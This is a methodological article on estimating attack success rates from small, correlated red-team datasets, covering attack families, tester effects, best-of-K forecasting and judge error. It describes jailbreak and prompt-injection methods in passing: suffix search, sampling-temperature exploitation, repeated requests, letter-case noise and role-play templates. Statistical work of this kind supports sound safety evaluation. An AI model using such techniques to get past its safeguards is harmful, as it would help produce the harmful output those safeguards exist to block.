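# Estimating attack success rates from small red-team datasets when the attacks are not independent

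## What a red-team dataset measures and why independence matters

Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find its flaws. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, describes it as a structured testing effort, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the system's developers. NTIA's *glossary of terms*, from the US telecommunications agency, adds that dedicated teams do most of this work and look for harmful outputs, unforeseen behaviour and openings for misuse. Testing a language model mostly involves writing prompts. A tester picks something the model should refuse, such as a request for help with a phishing website, and tries rewordings, role-play and disguises until the model complies or the tester gives up. Some testers are programs that generate attacks.

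A single successful attack proves that a flaw exists, which is all some red teams want to show. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use an "existence proof" and distinguish it from measurement. A team needs statistics once it reports an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found the rate in 66 of them.

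The statement "a quarter of our attacks worked" describes only the attacks the team tried, so it requires no statistical inference. Readers usually take it to mean that about a quarter of all attacks of this sort would work, including attacks that nobody has sent yet. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this generalization to a clinical trial, where doctors care less about the enrolled patients than about the patients who will get the drug later. The target rate is the success probability in that wider population of attacks, and the observed rate is an estimate of it. The quality of the estimate depends on how many attacks the team tried and how different they were from one another.

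### What one row holds

Each row of a red-team dataset records one attack, meaning one prompt or conversation that a tester sent to the system. A complete row would give the attack's goal (the harmful request behind it), its text, its family (the idea or template it is a variant of), the tester, the outcome (what the system did) and the judge's verdict on whether that outcome counts as success. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another model.

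Real datasets tend to lack some of this information. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks that 324 crowdworkers made on Anthropic's models. Each row holds the transcript, a short description of the tester's goal, an anonymous tester number and the tester's own rating of success from 0 to 4. No column records the attack's family, although the data contains families. Some workers asked for an insulting term for X that starts with the letter Y, and reused this template with many values of X and Y. The datasheet lists such attacks as redundant.

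*LLMail-Inject* (2025) comes from a challenge in which teams hid instructions in emails for an AI system to read. Its rows include a team number and a time. The 461,640 submissions contain only 208,095 distinct prompts. By contrast, JailbreakDB, the corpus of 445,752 jailbreak prompts that accompanies *SoK* (2025), has five columns, none of which records the tester or the outcome. An analyst therefore can't use that table alone to compute a success rate or check whether one tester produced most of the successes.

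An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of tries, and it depends on what counts as a try. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and 8,648 succeeded, a rate of 3.2%. But participants asked for a verdict only 67,634 times, and dividing by that count gives 12.8%. A paper should therefore report the denominator with the rate. Many papers also count goals where a reader would expect attacks, so a goal counts as a success if any of several tries at it worked.

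The judges' verdicts need the same care. Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 model responses to eight automated judges and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%.

### A running example

The following dataset is invented, and small enough to check by hand. Four testers, A to D, attack one chat model. Each tester has three ideas and writes five variants of each. The variants of one idea form a family, so there are 12 families and 60 attacks. Each attack goes to the model once, and one judge marks it as a success or a failure.

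| Tester | First family | Second family | Third family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 15 |
| B | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 15 |
| C | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The attack success rate, as a share of attacks, is 15/60, or 25%.

Sixty is a small number even for a modest exercise, but uneven contributions are common. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 48 students on a master's course produced 1,364 conversations. Ganguli and colleagues got about 80% of their attacks from about 50 of their workers, and Dziemian and colleagues note that a small number of skilled participants had an outsized influence on their results.

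### Bias, variance and the error bar

Suppose the red team started over many times, each time drawing 60 new attacks from the same population and recording the attack success rate.

Bias is the gap between the average of all those rates and the target rate. A judge that counts refusals as successes raises every rate, and collecting more attacks doesn't fix this. The direction of the bias can differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The judge's errors raise the expected measured rate to 60% for one system and lower it to 46% for the other.

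Variance measures how widely the rates scatter around their average, as the average squared distance from it. Two equally careful teams might write 60 attacks each and get success rates of 20% and 30%. Part of that scatter comes from which attacks each team happened to write. The rest comes from the model, which picks its words partly at random, so an attack can work on one try and fail on the next. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the success probabilities of the test questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that example, asking each question repeatedly removes at most two thirds of the variance. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only adding new questions reduces it.

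The standard error is the square root of the variance, which puts the scatter back into the units of the rate. Nobody can really start over many times, so analysts estimate it from the one dataset they have. For a rate p from n independent attacks the usual formula is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.25 and n = 60 this gives 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. Four times as many attacks would halve it.

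The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the rate, here from 14% to 36%. The 95% means that over many repetitions, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way should contain the target rate. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model evaluations, argues against using this method with fewer than a few hundred data points, so the range here would be rough even if the attacks were independent.

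The formula assumes that outcomes are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help you guess another, as with two tosses of a coin. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* (Jordan, 2018) describes independence in terms of measurements that are uncorrelated among samples. The outcomes of two attacks built on the same template are usually not independent, because whatever made one attack succeed is likely to make the other succeed too.

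Biologists use the term pseudoreplication for treating dependent observations as independent. In the standard example, a researcher takes blood from one rat in the morning and again in the afternoon. This gives two blood samples, but, as *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* points out, the sample size is still the number of rats.

### Why "60 attacks" overstates what the team learned

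In the running example, the variants correspond to the blood samples. In ten of the 12 families, all five variants worked or all five failed. In each of the other two, one variant's result differed from the other four. Someone who saw the result of one attack from each family and guessed the same result for the other four would nearly always be right, so the team learned rather little from the attacks after the first in each family.

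Suppose the testers now write five more variants per family, and these behave just as the first five did. The dataset has 120 rows and the rate is still 25%, but the formula's standard error falls from 5.6 points to 4.0. It falls even though the testers have only rephrased existing ideas, and the dataset still covers just 12 families.

If the attacks within each family had all succeeded or all failed, the 60 rows would have given exactly as much information as 12 independent observations. Miller explains that when scores within a cluster, a group of test items whose scores tend to agree, are all the same, the cluster acts as one observation. At a success rate of 25%, 12 independent observations have a standard error of 12.5 points, more than double that of 60 independent observations. Agreement within families in the example is slightly less than perfect, and analysts measure the degree of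 agreement with a number called the intraclass correlation.

The same problem occurs in real data. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times as large after allowing for the shared passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the same correction added only 10%, so the size of the effect varies a lot and can't be inferred from the number of rows.

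Attack families are only part of the problem, because success also varies by tester. Tester A produced 14 of the 15 successes with three ideas that nearly always worked, while the other three testers had one success in 45 attacks between them. The team would have reported a success rate of 2% if A had been absent, or 33% if D had been. Perhaps A is unusually skilled, or found a weakness that all three of A's families exploit. Either way, the target rate depends heavily on how common attackers like A are in the population the team cares about, and the team has only four testers from which to estimate that.

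The 25% estimate would still be unbiased if the testers and their ideas were a fair draw from the population. But repeated estimates would vary far more than 5.6 points suggests, and a reader of the report would have no way to know that.

### A fixed system needs an average, a fitted defence needs a held-out test

Many people who worry about a small dataset use cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and uses each in turn. Whether it can help depends on what the team is testing.

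A fixed system is one that nobody trained or tuned on the attacks in the dataset. Its success rate is a plain average, and splitting the data adds nothing to a plain average. Deal the 60 attacks into five equal parts of 12, and suppose these contain 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 successes. The five rates run from 42% down to 8%, and their average is 25%, as it must be for any deal into equal parts. (With unequal parts the same holds once each part counts in proportion to its size.)

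Leaving out one attack at a time also gives the original success rate. The rate among the remaining attacks is 14/59 when the omitted attack was a success and 15/59 when it was a failure, and the average over all 60 omissions is exactly 15/60. Statisticians call this procedure the jackknife. To get a standard error from it, they add up the squared distances of the 60 rates from their average, multiply the sum by 59/60, and take the square root, which gives 0.056 here. For a mean, this is algebraically the same as the ordinary standard error (in the version that divides by n − 1).

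The bootstrap, which redraws rows at random with replacement, has the same weakness as the ordinary standard error. Redrawing near-copies one row at a time does not make them independent evidence. Miller notes that dependence between questions violates the bootstrap's assumptions, and considers the method unnecessary for a simple average.

The case is different if the team uses the 60 attacks to fit a defence, such as a detector that reads incoming prompts and flags attacks. The team then needs to estimate the evasion rate, the share of attacks that the detector fails to flag. The crudest possible detector would store the 60 texts and flag exact matches. Its evasion rate on those texts would be 0%, but changing one word in any of them would let that attack through. Real detectors are less crude, but fitting always adapts a defence somewhat to the particular examples used, so testing on those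 examples underestimates the evasion rate, a bias that error bars do not show.

The cleanest test uses new attacks. Ganguli and colleagues used red-team conversations with one model to train safer ones, then had crowdworkers attack the safer models in fresh conversations. A team that cannot collect a second set of attacks can hold back some of the first, fit the detector to the rest and test it on those held back, repeating until every attack has been held back once. K-fold cross-validation holds back one of k parts at a time, and leave-one-out holds back a single attack. Under leave-one-out, the crude detector's evasion rate is 100%, as it should be, because whichever attack the team holds back is missing from the store and gets through.

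Suppose the team improves the detector slightly, so that it flags any prompt built on the same template as a stored attack. Under leave-one-out, the store still contains four other variants of each held-back attack, so the detector flags every one and the team reports an evasion rate of 0%. If a fifth tester then writes five variants of a thirteenth template, all five evade the detector.

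## Choosing which success rate to estimate

The 25% in the running example is the share of the 60 attacks that succeeded, with each attack weighted equally, tried once and scored by one judge. Another team could use the same testers and model and get a very different rate without making a mistake, by letting the testers try each goal ten times or by counting attack families instead of individual attacks. So a team has to choose which rate to estimate before it calculates error bars.

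### Writing down the population

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the target rate with what they call a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- a success criterion, s, which settles for any goal and any response whether the response really counts as a success
- a goal distribution, D, which is the population of harmful requests the team cares about, including how common each one is
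- the conditions, C, which cover everything else about the attack, such as what the attacker knows, which methods are available and how many attempts the attacker gets.

The target rate is the probability that an attack under conditions C, on a random goal from D, meets criterion s. A red team can only approximate s with a judge and D with a list of goals, and either approximation can be poor.

Chu and colleagues (2024) give an example of a poor list. They compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, using 160 prompts that they wrote to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. The models complied with between 31% and 52% of these prompts without any jailbreak. Those rates are less alarming in light of the prompts themselves, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in the "Political Activities" category against OpenAI's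 policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that the policy plainly allows. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those rates may well be accurate for the ten prompts, but they are weak evidence of how often the models break the policy.

The same problem affects comparisons between types of harm. If attacks succeed on 60% of the adult-content goals and 20% of the crime goals, the model may be weaker on adult content, or whoever wrote the adult-content goals may have chosen milder ones. The comparison makes sense if both sets of goals are drawn from a population that exists independently of the red team, such as the harmful requests that real users send.

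The invented team in the running example never specified a population, and the same dataset gives different estimates for different populations. If the team wants to know how the model will fare against people like its own testers, each sending one attack, then the four testers are a very small sample of the relevant attackers, and 25% is a sensible estimate. If it wants to know whether a skilled specialist can break the model, tester A may be the only relevant tester, and the estimate is then 14/15, or 93%.

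### Counting by attack, by family or by tester

Weights matter most when some ideas have many more variants than others. Suppose one tester finds a template that works and writes 40 variants of it, all of which succeed. The rest of the team writes 20 unrelated attacks, and two succeed. The success rate is 42/60, or 70%, if each attack counts equally. It is 3/21, or 14%, if each family counts equally, because the 40 variants form one family and each of the other 20 attacks is its own family.

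The 70% is the chance that a random attack from the team's log works. It predicts what will happen after release only if outside attackers use the template as heavily as the team did, for two attacks in every three. This is plausible, because people do copy jailbreaks that work. The 14% is the chance that a random idea works, which is closer to what a team needs if it wants to know how often a new idea will succeed. But counting by family gives a template that thousands of people are copying no more weight than an unusual attack that one tester tried once.

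Both are special cases of a weighted average,

target rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where p₁ is the success probability of attacks in the first family, w₁ is that family's share of the population, and so on. Counting by attack sets each weight to the family's share of the dataset. Counting by family makes all the weights equal. A team with better information can use it. If logs from a similar product suggest that 30% of attacks use the template and the rest resemble the 20 single attacks, the estimate is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 10%, or 37%.

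The same issue arises when testers write different numbers of attacks. In the running example everyone wrote 15, so counting by attack and counting by tester both give 25%. Now suppose tester A writes 45 attacks, of which 42 succeed. The rate by attack rises to 43/90, or 48%. The average of the four testers' own success rates is still 25%, because it gives each tester equal weight. In a dataset like the one from Ganguli and colleagues, where a minority of the workers wrote most of the attacks, the choice could change the estimate a great deal.

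Counting by family also requires a rule for families in which some variants work and others fail. Averaging the families' success rates gives 25% in the running example. Counting a family as broken if any of its variants worked gives 4 of 12, or 33%. The second figure tends to rise as testers write more variants, so two teams can compare it only if they wrote the same number per family. Both methods require the team to decide first which attacks belong together, and the next section covers ways to measure their similarity.

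### What happens when only the winners stay in the data

Red teams tend to save their successful attacks. If the team in the running example had saved only those, its dataset would have 15 rows and a success rate of 100%. No later analysis could recover the 25% success rate, because the dataset would not include the number of attempts.

A collection of past successes is still useful for checking whether old attacks work against a new version of the system. But the resulting success rate is for attacks that broke the old version. It is weak evidence of how often new attacks would succeed, since testers would write those while working with the new version.

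Attacks saved because they succeeded once tend to succeed less often when rerun, even against the same system. Suppose half of a team's attacks can never work and the other half work 20% of the time. The team sends each attack once and keeps those that succeed. The saved attacks all come from the better half, so about 20% of them will work when the team runs them again, despite their recorded success rate of 100%. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) describe a case of this kind from their tests of repeated jailbreak attempts. They used a published method with a reported success rate of 80% to generate a prompt, which worked in 5 of 10 attempts on the model they had built it for.

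Stopping after the first success can inflate the estimated success rate. Testers naturally do this because they have met the goal and have others to try. Suppose every goal has a 10% chance of success per attempt, and testers work on each one until they succeed. If the team divides one success by the number of attempts for each goal, then averages the results, it gets about 26%. The average is too high because a goal met on the first attempt contributes 100%, and a goal that takes many attempts can't contribute less than zero to offset it.

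Dividing all the successes by all the attempts fixes this example, but it fails when goals differ in difficulty. Suppose half the goals have a 50% chance of success per attempt and half have a 5% chance. Testers need 2 attempts on average to achieve an easy goal and 20 to achieve a hard one. Most attempts are therefore on hard goals, and the pooled rate is about 2 successes in 22 attempts, or 9%, while the average chance per attempt across goals is 27.5%.

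When testers stop early, the team can still get a usable rate in two ways. It can count only the first attempt at each goal, which happens whether or not the tester stops later. Or it can report the share of goals achieved within a fixed number of attempts, provided the testers made that many attempts at every goal they did not achieve. Both methods require a log of failed attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues report that they had to run new experiments for their case study because the logs other researchers had released were not detailed enough to reanalyze.

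Picking the best of several attack templates also selects on success. If a team tries 20 unrelated templates on the same 20 goals, and each template works on 10% of goals overall, the best-looking template will succeed on about 24% of those 20 goals on average, by luck. A team that wants to report the success rate of its best template should pick the template using one set of goals and measure it on another.

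### Several attempts at one goal

Published success rates that count goals differ in how many attempts each goal gets. Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a comparison by Huang and colleagues (2023) of two ways to attack Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The older method, GCG, runs a 500-step search for a string of characters to add to the end of a prompt, then draws a single response from the model. It succeeded on 31% of goals. Huang and colleagues' method, generation exploitation, leaves the goal's wording unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, then used a scoring model to choose the most promising response and gave it to the judge. This method succeeded on 89% of goals.

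Huang and colleagues compared a one-shot rate (31%) with what is essentially a best-of-392 rate (89%) when they concluded that their method was more effective. If a model complies with a request in 1% of its responses, a single try will almost always fail, but the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also counting GCG as successful on a goal if any of 392 strings from its search works.

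They also reran the experiment with 49 responses per goal under every setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature is the main control on randomness), while the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. So most of the apparent benefit of changing the settings came from allowing many tries.

One simple attack is to send the same harmful request repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat, using Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts and sampling 50 responses per prompt at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods that Chu and colleagues evaluated also had around 50 tries per goal and reached 88% on this model, while most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different judges and many of the 160 prompts are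 not very harmful. Still, anyone who reports a best-of-50 rate for a clever attack should show that the attack beats 50 plain repetitions.

#### Why the usual conversion formula fails

A team that has measured a one-shot success rate may want to know the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed. The obvious formula is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the one-shot rate and K is the number of attempts. With p = 0.1 and K = 10, it gives 65.1%.

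The formula is correct if every goal has the same 10% chance of success per attempt. Suppose instead that half the goals have no chance and the other half have a 20% chance. The one-shot rate is still 10%. Ten attempts break a goal in the second half with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89.3%, so they succeed on 44.6% of all goals. More attempts can't raise that rate above 50%.

The formula goes wrong because attempts at the same goal are not independent, for much the same reason that variants of one template are not. In this example, if the first attempt at a goal succeeds, the goal must be in the breakable half, so the second attempt has a 20% chance of success rather than 10%. After a failure, the chance drops to 8.9%. Ten attempts at one goal therefore give less new information than one attempt at each of ten goals, and making ten attempts at each goal breaks fewer goals than the formula predicts.

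Real success probabilities vary this much. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and sent each one 50 times to another copy of GPT-4o, with a third copy as the judge. Many attacks almost never worked, and a separate group worked much more often. The ordinary one-shot rate is the average of these 384 success rates, so it doesn't distinguish a set of attacks that all work occasionally from a set where most are useless and a few are reliable.

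#### Allowing goals to differ

A better formula needs a description of how the success probability varies from goal to goal. A common choice is the beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and can take many shapes. It has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a/(a + b). When a is small, many goals have success probabilities close to zero.

Call a goal's success probability θ. Given θ, attempts at that goal are independent, so all K of them fail with probability (1 − θ)ᴷ. Averaging over the beta distribution gives the share of goals that are still unbroken after K attempts:

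∫₀¹ (1 − θ)ᴷ · θᵃ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b) dθ = B(a, b + K) / B(a, b).

Here B(a, b) is the beta function, the constant that makes the area under the curve equal to 1. The integral is easy because multiplying by (1 − θ)ᴷ only raises one exponent, from b − 1 to b + K − 1, which leaves another beta function. The ratio on the right can be written as a product of K fractions:

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + K − 1)/(a + b + K − 1).

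The best-of-K success rate is 1 minus this product. The first fraction is the chance that the first attempt at a goal fails. The second is the chance that the next attempt also fails, given that the first did, and so on. Each fraction is closer to 1 than the one before, because the goals that remain after many failed attempts tend to be the hard ones.

With a = 1 and b = 9, the average success probability is 10%, and the product for ten attempts simplifies to 9/19. This is the share of goals on which all ten attempts fail, so at least one attempt succeeds on the other 52.6%. The following table compares four populations of goals that all have a one-shot success rate of 10%.

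| Success probability across goals | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every goal | 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |
| Beta with a = 1, b = 9 | 10% | 52.6% | 91.7% |
| Beta with a = 0.4, b = 3.6 | 10% | 42.7% | 74.7% |
| 0% for half, 20% for half | 10% | 44.6% | 50.0% |

A team that sends each attack once can't tell these populations apart. It needs several attempts at each goal.

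#### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this formula into a forecasting method that they call SABER. They make a modest number of attempts, n, at each goal and count the successes. They then find the values of a and b that make those counts most likely, and use the fact that for large numbers of attempts the unbroken share shrinks in proportion to K⁻ᵃ. The version that worked best in most of their tests starts from the success rate observed after n attempts and predicts the rate after N attempts as

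1 − (1 − rate after n) × (n/N)ᵃ.

In the third row of the table, a is 0.4 and 25.3% of goals are unbroken after 100 attempts. Raising the number of attempts to 1,000 multiplies that share by 0.1⁰·⁴, or 0.40, which leaves 10.1% unbroken and predicts a success rate of 89.9%. The exact formula gives 89.8%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 goals from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. They predicted the best-of-1,000 rate from 100 attempts per goal. Across the 12 combinations, the predictions differed from the measured rate by an average of 1.66 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the errors in its results average 1.66. The largest error was 6 points, for an attack that randomly alters letters and capitals in the prompt.

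For comparison, they tried a simpler method that applies 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ to each goal's observed success rate and averages the results. This method allows goals to differ, but its estimates were off by 12 percentage points on average and never exceeded the measured rate. It assigns a success probability of zero to any goal with no successes in 100 attempts, however many more attempts are made. Many such goals have a small but nonzero chance of success on each attempt and will be broken within 1,000 attempts.

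SABER has the opposite weakness because it assumes a beta distribution, under which every goal has some chance of success and the predicted rate always approaches 100% with enough attempts. In the last row of the table, the true rate never exceeds 50%. Feng and colleagues offer an extended version for this case, in which some fraction of goals is unbreakable and the rate levels off below 100%. But 100 failed attempts are about equally likely whether a goal's success probability is zero or one in 10,000, so the data can't determine how large that fraction is. A single beta curve may also fit badly if success probabilities form separate groups, as they did for Freenor and colleagues, who suggest using one beta curve per group.

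Small datasets make the forecast less accurate, though not drastically in these tests. The average error was 1.7 points when Feng and colleagues fitted the curve to 159 goals, 2.1 with 80 goals, and 2.9 with 40. All of these goals came from the same benchmark, and the curve has to be fitted again for a new set of goals or a new judge.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger, so a ranking based on single attempts may not hold for an attacker who makes many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random-letters attack did worse than a trained attack model called ADV-LLM when each had one attempt, but it had overtaken ADV-LLM by the 15th attempt. At 1,000 attempts, the random-letters attack succeeded on 93% of goals and ADV-LLM on 75%, as scored by the same judge.

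The simple formula is right even though goals differ if an attacker picks a new goal at random for every attempt and accepts a success on any of them. The attempts are then independent, and each has the same overall chance of success. With a one-shot rate of 10%, ten such attempts produce at least one success 65.1% of the time. An example is an attacker who wants an embarrassing screenshot and doesn't mind what it shows. The best-of-K rates above apply to an attacker who wants one particular thing.

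### Judge errors

So far the judge has been perfect. Suppose the true attack success rate is α. The judge correctly counts some share of the real successes, known as the true positive rate or TPR, and wrongly counts some share of the failures, known as the false positive rate or FPR. The measured rate will on average be

expected rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues' two systems from the previous section share a true rate of 50%, but the formula gives them different expected measured rates. The paper's figures imply that for one system the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so the expected rate is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5, or 60%. For the other, the TPR is 0.76 and the FPR is 0.16, which gives 46%. The judge therefore overestimates the first system's rate and underestimates the second's. Its overall accuracy is the same for both systems, so reporting accuracy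 would not reveal these errors.

False positives inflate the measured success rate most when attacks rarely work, as is usually the case for a well-defended system. If the true rate is 1% and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of only 0.05, the expected measured rate is 5.9%, and most of the measured successes are refusals or nonsense that the judge wrongly counted.

Allowing many attempts makes this worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, then 50 harmless responses to one goal have a 39% chance of producing at least one false success. It is therefore worth reading the responses behind high best-of-K rates, including the 83% from repeating plain requests. The responses in that experiment were generated at a very high temperature, where models often produce garbled text, and Huang and colleagues had already found that their own judge flagged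 some responses containing no real words.

Judges make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), who found that two of their judges repeatedly misclassified a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful. In the same work, the choice of judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable to their attack. The success rate was 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% on Claude Haiku according to a rule-based judge, but 36% and 64% according to a judge built on ChatGPT. Judge errors can also depend on the attack method. For example, strings of nonsense characters may cause a model to give rambling answers that an automated judge misclassifies as compliance.

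If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the first system above, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 50%, which is the correct rate. To find the error rates, people have to label a sample of responses by hand, separately for each system and preferably for each attack method. Dividing by 0.60 also makes the standard error 1.67 times as large, before accounting for uncertainty in the TPR and FPR, which are estimated from a limited sample. With a small dataset, the corrected rate can be negative, which suggests that the measured successes may all be judge errors.

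### Verdicts that change when the judge is asked again

A judge that is itself a language model can give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis and colleagues measured the effect for four attack methods and five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as judges. They asked for ten verdicts and counted a success only if all ten were harmful. Compared with accepting one harmful verdict, this lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in every configuration they tried. For PAIR, a method in which one language model writes attacks on another, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

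With the judge's temperature set to zero, its verdicts stopped varying and the ten-verdict rate equalled the one-verdict rate, so the fall came from randomness in the judge. Raising the temperature from zero to 1.0 lowered the ten-verdict rate by 15 to 54 percentage points. The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, was for Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns. The paper's introduction describes the 54 points as inflation of the one-verdict rate, which doesn't match the detailed results. The exact sizes are uncertain because the paper gives the number of test prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another. Heavily safeguarded commercial models may also behave differently, according to the paper.

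They recommend asking for more than five verdicts because a single verdict overstates the success rate. Requiring unanimous verdicts removes false alarms but also discards real successes. If a judge recognizes a harmful response 90% of the time and its verdicts are independent, it will flag only 35% of harmful responses in all ten verdicts. A team that only wants less noise can average the ten verdicts, which doesn't change the expected rate, and then correct for the judge's error rates as above. Requiring unanimity makes more sense as a separate measure of how clear-cut the successes are.

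Setting the judge's temperature to zero reduces noise, but the judge can still make the same error every time. Some noise may also remain. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent harmless test questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten times each at temperature zero, only 58.5% of the comparisons between answers were exact matches.

### Cases that nobody can call

Human judges are sometimes unsure whether an attack succeeded, too. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities each spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots repeat stereotypes about people like them. The participants rated their own attacks, with an "ambiguous" option added to the usual scale. Of 82 attempts, they rated 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as ambiguous.

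The success rate depends heavily on those 14:

| Treatment of the 14 ambiguous attempts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 52/82 | 63% |
| Leave them out | 52/68 | 76% |
| Count them as successes | 66/82 | 80% |

Leaving out the ambiguous attempts amounts to assuming that they would split the same way as the clear ones, with about three successes for every failure. There is no particular reason to believe that, since they are the cases the participants found hardest.

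Kim and colleagues found two main reasons why cases were ambiguous. In some, a single response contained both harmful and safe material, such as a stereotype along with an objection to it. A clearer success criterion could settle these by saying whether a disclaimer cancels the harm. In others, the response was harmful, but the participant had asked for the stereotype so directly that it seemed unfair to blame the chatbot. The team has to decide whether such direct requests belong in the threat model, which a better judge can't settle. If they don't belong, the team should exclude those attempts from both the numerator and the denominator.

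Choosing a judge also partly means choosing whose opinion counts. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Experts may agree on what a dangerous answer looks like for a goal like building a weapon, but there may be no single correct verdict for stereotypes. The success criterion for stereotypes therefore has to specify whose judgment it reflects.

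Kim and colleagues mainly studied how the work affected the participants, and didn't set out to estimate a rate for any one system. Participants chose which chatbot to attack, so the 82 attempts are spread over ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity. Participants also reused approaches that worked. One made eight attempts, five of which used role-play with a different character each time, such as a job interviewer or a blind date. Each of the three rates in the table therefore mixes four products and gives extra weight to the ideas that participants repeated. A team that wants a rate from a study like this should choose one system, fix the weighting and the rule for ambiguous cases before anyone reads the responses, and publish the counts so that readers can apply a different rule.

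## Finding out which attacks depend on one another

Counting by family requires a list of families, which most red-team datasets lack. So an analyst has to work out which attacks tend to succeed or fail together, and then measure how strong that tendency is.

### Why attacks share an outcome

The most obvious cause of dependence is a shared template, a prompt with a slot for the harmful request. If the text around the slot gets past a model's defences for one request, it often does so for many others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents (models that can use tools) to break their rules. One template from the competition worked on between 33% and 58% of the tested goals across five models, with little changed except the request. As these rates show, attacks that share a template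 don't always have the same outcome.

Attacks can also share a goal. A model may refuse one request however a tester words it and readily comply with another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case while testing jailbreak detectors. Every prompt in one released set of attacks contained the same underlying request, and the prompts differed mainly in the string of characters added to the end. A detector's result on that set might therefore have depended on that request.

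To check, they built 850 prompts, each with a different request, but kept the template and the added strings. The results hardly changed. MTK, a detector that examines a model's internal activity, flagged 11.4% of the original prompts and 11.2% of the new ones on Llama 2, and 0.2% and 0.7% on Llama 3. But when they removed the added strings from the 850 prompts, MTK flagged 94% on Llama 2 and 97% on Llama 3. On these two models, the way the attack was built mattered far more than the request, so the 850 prompts still behave much like one family.

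The same experiments show how closely the outcomes of attacks in one family can be linked. MTK gives each prompt a score and flags those above a threshold. On Llama 2, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5.4% of real users' harmless prompts caught 11.4% of the 500 attacks in the original set. A slightly lower threshold, which wrongly flagged 7.6%, caught all of them because the rest had scored just below the first threshold.

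Human testers also repeat themselves. Ganguli and colleagues paid workers a fixed sum for each set of five conversations, so workers could earn money faster by reusing a template. Testers also differ in skill, and a skilled tester's attacks may all work even when they look unrelated.

Attacks from the same search also depend on one another. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes adaptive attacks, whether by programs or by people, as a loop in which each attempt builds on feedback from earlier ones. Consecutive attempts in one search may differ by only a few words.

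Finally, testers copy one another or learn from the same public examples, and you can't detect this from tester numbers. Attacks in pooled public datasets can also be related, because each dataset reflects the habits of whoever built it, much as a tester's attacks reflect the tester's. *SoK: PIAtlas*, a 2026 survey of prompt injections (not the paper behind JailbreakDB), sorts about 4,700 templates into ten groups. In six of the ten, only one source dataset supplied 15% or more of the templates.

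### How much comes from a few people

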